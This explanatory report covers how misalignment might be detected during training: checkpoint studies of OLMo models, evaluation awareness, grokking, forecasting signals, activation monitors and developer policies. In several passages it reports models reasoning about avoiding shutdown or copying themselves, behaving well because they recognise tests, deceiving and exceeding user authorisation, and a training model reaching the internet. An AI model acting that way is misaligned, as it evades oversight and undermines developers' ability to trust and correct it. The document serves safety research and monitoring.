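Misalignment does not always keep growing once it appears. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B-Think through 16 checkpoints. The model comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes checkpoints from throughout the model's training. It first learns from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

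At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model the same 76 tasks to test whether it reasoned about goals that could help an AI achieve almost any aim, such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. The table gives the share of tasks on which a judge model found such reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Share of tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
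| After paired answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show an improvement and miss the rise between them. The apparently abrupt increase from step 175 to step 200 amounts to nine tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The two judge models also agreed on only 55% of the answers at step 200, the lowest agreement at any checkpoint. The later decline is better supported, because it continues over several checkpoints and the judges agreed on 88% of the answers at the end.

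Even that decline might be only partly due to better behaviour. The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. If the model reasoned at greater length later in training, the limit would have cut off more of its answers before they reached a conclusion that the judge could mark as dangerous.

The total also obscures changes in both directions. At step 200, the model gave concerning answers on 22 tasks where it had not after the first stage, and no longer gave them on six others. The tasks measure what the model writes, so they cannot show whether it has a lasting aim of its own, and Alparslan and colleagues do not claim that they can.

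### Recognising a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that signs of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no training against deception.

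*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that the same research found that reasoning about being evaluated caused the models to take fewer covert actions. A rise in evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer without making it safer. The starting and final figures alone cannot show whether awareness rose suddenly, steadily, or through rises and falls like those in the OLMo model's answers.

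Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, report that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-weight OLMo model said it was being evaluated. According to Heidari and colleagues' summary of the paper's wider results, such statements were negligible during the initial training on large amounts of text, increased when the model learned from example answers, fell when it learned from paired answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning.

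Heidari and colleagues compared these statements with the model's internal activity. They calculated the direction in that activity that separated prompts describing a real user from prompts describing an evaluator. The initial model already had such a direction. It changed considerably during training on example answers, then stayed almost the same through the later stages. In the larger model, however, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 3.4% after the example answers to 6.1% at the end, so much of the internal change came before the last rise in these answers. Four checkpoints are too few to show whether the change within any one stage was abrupt.

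The size of the rise also depended on the judge's scale. In the smaller model, the share of answers scoring above zero on a conservative scale from 0 to 3 went from 0.5% in the initial version to 3.7% after training on the example answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the share was 9% in the initial version and more than half in every later version.

Internal awareness and stated awareness were also only weakly related across prompts. OpenAI argues that researchers should study this kind of reasoning throughout training, because a model may stop expressing it legibly. If so, a fall in stated awareness could mean the model recognises fewer tests, or only that it has stopped mentioning them.

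## What would give warning during a model's training

In small models, researchers have forecast a sudden new ability by measuring slower changes inside the network. They have not shown that they can forecast misalignment in a large model this way. The best forecasts depend on knowing which internal mechanism forms first, and researchers have not established one for misalignment. Late detection may still be good enough, because a developer can usually return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas a doctor cannot restore a patient's earlier cells. It is not good enough if the model does harm during training or behaves well only because it recognises the tests.

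### How far the comparison with tumours holds

In a tumour, selection acts on damage that arises largely at random in many competing cells. Ordinary training adjusts a single set of weights in small steps, each in a calculated direction. Reinforcement learning is a little closer to selection because it strengthens the more successful of a model's varied attempts, but those attempts all come from one model rather than from separate lineages.

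Tumours and models also tend to differ in whether the cause or the effect is abrupt. Chromothripsis happens abruptly, but its effect can take decades to appear, as when a kidney cell loses 3p in childhood and its descendants form a tumour in middle age. In a model, the weights can change in small steps for a long time before behaviour changes abruptly. The closest thing in training to an abrupt cause like chromothripsis is a developer's decision, such as switching to new data or a new scoring program, and the developer knows when that happened.

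Intermediate stages need not be lost in training, because a developer can save checkpoints and test them later, or repeat the run. But as in cancer screening, tests can be too far apart to catch a brief warning sign, and a sign can appear in many cases that never lead to harm.

### Grokking in modular addition

Grokking is the clearest example of slow change beneath a sudden one. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network can abruptly improve on new examples long after it has learned its training examples.

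Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training example correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

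The finished network adds numbers by turning them into rotations. For a frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* by the angle 2π*ka*/113. Adding the angles for *a* and *b* gives the angle for their sum, and going round the full circle subtracts 113 automatically. For each possible answer *c*, the network then calculates

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This equals 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for any other. One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost 1. In the example above, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 with *k* = 14. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer 45 would score about 1.4.

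To check this explanation, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. The network did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before without the other 95%.

### Measuring progress in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues used these five frequencies to define two progress measures, both forms of loss, which is high when predictions are poor. Restricted loss keeps only these frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method works alone. Excluded loss removes only these frequencies and covers only the training examples. If it is low, the network can still answer those examples from memory.

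| Passes through the data | Loss on training examples | Loss on new examples | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | The network memorises, and both measures show no use of the rotation method |
| 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises as the rotation method forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling as the memorised solution disappears |

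The change depends on weight decay, a standard part of training that constantly shrinks the weights towards zero. Both solutions fit the training examples, but the rotation method needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it. Performance on new examples improves abruptly only when the network loses the memorised solution. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok this task. The internal change was also uneven, because in the last phase the weights shrank faster and became much more concentrated on a few frequencies.

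A researcher can calculate restricted loss only after learning which frequencies matter, and Nanda and colleagues identified them by reverse-engineering the trained network. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their measures applied only to this task and that they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

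Grokking may be of little use for understanding large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Researchers had produced it with other kinds of data, such as images, by making the network's initial weights much larger than usual. Grokking shows that a sudden change in behaviour can follow a slower internal one, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

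### Forecasting one ability in advance

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast the emergence of induction, with a stated time and a count of false alarms. Induction is a language model's ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. If a document has mentioned "Anna Petrova" and the word "Anna" appears again, induction makes "Petrova" a likely next word. Earlier research had found that a component called the previous-token head forms before induction does. It carries information from each token to the position after it, which induction needs to find what followed "Anna" last time.

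Howe trained 30 small models with the same settings but different random starting weights, on an invented language with many repeated passages. An alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of warning because it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

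To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not develop induction, either because their text had no repeated passages or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helped with ordinary prediction. The previous-token head formed for that reason, and all ten models that could not develop induction set off the alarm. In the terms used for Barrett's oesophagus, the head was a sign of susceptibility rather than of an event.

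Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. This combined alarm came a median of 1,900 steps before induction appeared. The appropriate alarm for each language never went off in the 33 models that could not develop the ability. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%.

The delay after the alarm also depended on the speed of training. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, made the delay 2.27 times as long. Howe got better forecasts by multiplying the alarm step by 1.19, because the alarm typically came 84% of the way to induction. For an alarm at step 5,000, this rule predicts induction at about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. Howe set the rule before testing it on five new runs, and induction appeared within the predicted range in all five.

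These tests are unusually careful, but they come from one independent researcher who studied a single ability in two-layer models. The forecasts also depend on hindsight, because researchers had learned from earlier models that the previous-token head comes first. To forecast misalignment this way, they would need a mechanism that reliably precedes it and comparison runs in which it cannot develop. Howe points out that developers of the largest models have only one run of each and no such comparisons.

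### Signals that need no known mechanism

Other researchers have looked for signs that a network is about to change, whatever it is learning. Several of these signs come from the loss landscape, a surface whose height at each point is the loss for one setting of the weights. Its curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports that the weights of grokking networks moved mostly along one direction. Curvature in the other directions rose 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Blocking movement in those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner, so high curvature alone is not the cause.

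The local learning coefficient measures how much the weights can change without harming performance. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. For small *ε*, this volume is roughly proportional to *ε* raised to a power *λ*, which is the coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, *x* and *y*. If the loss is *x*² + *y*², then *λ* is 1. If the loss is just *x*², then *y* can change without affecting it, and *λ* is ½. A change in *λ* during training can mark a new stage of learning. According to Howe, however, Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to identify stages in retrospect, so their work does not show how many false alarms it would raise if used to predict them.

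Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's internal variation is spread over different directions, and it falls when a few directions dominate. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts the time left before grokking from the gap between the current entropy and a critical value. The predicted time is proportional to the gap raised to the power 1.65, so halving the gap cuts the predicted time to about 32%. The formula explained about half of the variation in timing, and the paper reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps.

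That warning is of limited use because it starts when the prediction error first falls below 20%, and nobody can know the error until grokking has happened. The researchers also fitted the formula only to runs that grokked, so the fit gives no false-alarm rate. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a different measure, concludes that spectral measures generally give little advance warning, and notes that the overall size of the weights usually shifts only at or after the transition.

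The remaining signals use the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the loss would change if each weight moved. Its size is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, so slopes of 3, 4 and 12 give a size of 13. *ILDR* describes a method that averages gradients over time:

average now = *α* × previous average + (1 − *α*) × current gradient

With *α* at 0.9, a slope that alternates between +1 and −1 averages about 0.05 in size, while a constant slope of +1 averages close to 1. A rise in the average therefore shows that successive steps are going in the same direction, which can happen as a network begins to generalise.

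For misalignment, the most relevant gradient signal is the peak that Arnold and Lörch found, which came before fine-tuned models changed their behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* predicts that the delay between the peak and the change is proportional to the logarithm of the number of basic representations the model has, divided by *κ*. Here *κ* is how strongly the model's internal picture of itself affects its processing. If *κ* stays the same, going from a thousand representations to a million should double the delay. The prediction fails if the delay does not grow logarithmically with the model's capability, or if the delay does not depend on the rank of the LoRA fine-tuning.

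The paper presents this formula as a conjecture, and the evidence it cites supports the order of events but not the size of the delay. In practice, a monitor can recognise a peak only after the gradient has started to fall, and ordinary changes in the data can also produce large gradients. Without a count of peaks in harmless runs, a developer cannot tell how often the signal would give a false alarm.

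Howe's own failures are a reason to be cautious about all such general signals. One signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but it raised false alarms in new runs and turned out to detect mainly Howe's experimental changes to training. Forecasts based on the size of the weights gave no warning once Howe held that size fixed. In one set of arithmetic runs, no method could keep false alarms to 5%, because networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than those that did.

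### A monitor for misalignment itself

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor specifically for misalignment. They chose seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they calculated a direction from the difference between a model's internal activity when told to show the trait and when told to do the opposite. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model's average activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model used these seven measurements to estimate the share of misaligned answers, and an estimate above 6% raised an alarm.

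The researchers calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the 251 safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where behavioural test results crossed the same threshold.

The monitor estimates how misaligned a model is now, so it is closer to a quick test than to a forecast. It would mainly show developers when to run slower, more expensive tests of behaviour. The seven directions add useful detail because the overall amount of change can mislead. Two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model had moved about equally far along the main line of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The monitor may need recalibrating for a different model or training method. When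 the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the amount of change levelled off by step 10 and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

### How often to test checkpoints

The rule for cancer screening also applies here, with training steps in place of years. If a precursor lasts 100 steps and a perfect test takes place every 500, the chance of catching it is 100/500, or one in five. The table compares this with a precursor that lasts 975 steps, the median warning in Howe's first experiment.

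| Duration of precursor | Tests every 100 steps | Every 500 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 975 steps | 100% | 100% | 49% |

A developer also needs time to respond. If that takes 600 steps, only an alarm in the first 375 of the precursor's 975 steps comes early enough. Testing every 500 steps would then give warning early enough in 75% of cases instead of all of them. The right spacing between tests also depends on the learning rate, since a higher one can shorten the precursor.

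Saving a checkpoint usually takes far fewer resources than testing it, so a developer can save many and test few. Suppose a test finds misalignment and there are 100 untested checkpoints since the last good result. The developer can find the onset with about seven more tests by testing the middle one, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This works only if misalignment persists once it appears. In the OLMo model that Alparslan and colleagues followed, concerning answers rose and then fell again, so this search could miss the rise.

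### When a late alarm is early enough

A warning before the change is valuable but not always necessary. If misalignment lasts until the end of training, a test just before release can still find it, and developers can sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint with little loss of skill. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the coding skill without the misalignment.

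OpenAI caught one such problem before release in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that internal tests had found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor. The model also went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI cancelled the release, losing time and computing power, but hoped to use the same base model for new rounds of reinforcement learning.

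Late detection fails if the model can do harm during training. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. Restoring an earlier checkpoint cannot undo what a model has done outside the company. It also cannot correct other models trained on data or scores from the misaligned one.

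Late detection can also fail if a model recognises tests, because it may behave well in all of them. Repeating the same test before release would then give the same false reassurance. Internal measures such as Nghiem and colleagues' may help because they do not depend on what the model writes, though recognising a test could also affect the model's internal activity.

A restored checkpoint may also be less safe than it looks. In the modular-addition network, a checkpoint from pass 9,000 still did badly on new examples, but most of the rotation method had already formed. Continuing the same training from there would have led to the same jump. If misalignment builds up in a similar way, the developer has to change the training as well as restore the checkpoint.

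### Setting alarms and tracing the cause

If misalignment grows gradually, the trend over many checkpoints matters more than any single result. Suppose each test uses 400 answers and the true rate of misaligned answers rises from 2% to 3%. The standard error of the difference between two tests is about 1.1 percentage points, so a single comparison would probably miss the rise. Combining ten tests from before the rise and ten from after cuts the standard error to about 0.35 points, which makes the rise fairly clear. The tests can be far apart, provided there are enough of them before the rate becomes dangerous.

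If misalignment can begin suddenly, a model's passing earlier tests is little reassurance. The interval between tests matters more, because it limits how long a misaligned model can run unnoticed. The developer has to decide how long is acceptable. A model that can use tools or reach a network needs closer monitoring than one that only answers arithmetic questions.

As in cancer screening, frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If errors are independent and each test has a 2% false-alarm rate, a run with 100 safe checkpoints has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that to about 4%, but delays the response by one interval. The delay matters little if misalignment grows slowly, but could be harmful if it appears suddenly in a model that can act. In that case, it is safer to pause at the first alarm and investigate.

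The examples used between the last good checkpoint and the first bad one may not be the cause of a sudden change. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same examples in every pass, so no new example triggered its jump, and the rotation method had been forming for thousands of passes. The shape of the learning curve does not identify the cause either. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that the starting weights, weight decay and amount of data can produce similar curves through different mechanisms.

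A better test is to restart from several earlier checkpoints and vary one thing at a time. If removing the suspect examples prevents the change, they were probably necessary for it. If the change still happens, the cause is probably earlier in training or in the training method. When misalignment is gradual, no single stretch of training stands out, so the developer may have to compare whole runs with and without a particular kind of data.

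### What developers say about evidence during training

OpenAI has published increasingly detailed requirements for training. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability, and during development only for systems at the more dangerous "Critical" level. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that by August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI had also expanded a system that checks internal activity at every token the model produces. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity that triggered it.

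In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star", so the company does not claim to meet it yet.

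The guidelines address several weaknesses of late detection. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should set limits that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests. They should also use checkpoints from the run to look for gaps in the systems that contain the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model after training.

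Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before each new stage. It also tests monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe conduct from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI keeps frontier models off the live internet during training because it cannot yet rely on their alignment then.

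OpenAI has since proposed shared limits for the industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, from late November 2026, argued that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, the first of which would focus on monitorability. The details remain open. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that an earlier version, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, did not specify what progress in monitoring would allow developers to pass a limit, or who would verify it. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

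OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could show when a model has become capable enough to need stricter tests, but it does not measure alignment. It is also calculated directly from the loss on text, and in Howe's experiment the training loss gave only 50 steps' warning of an ordinary ability.
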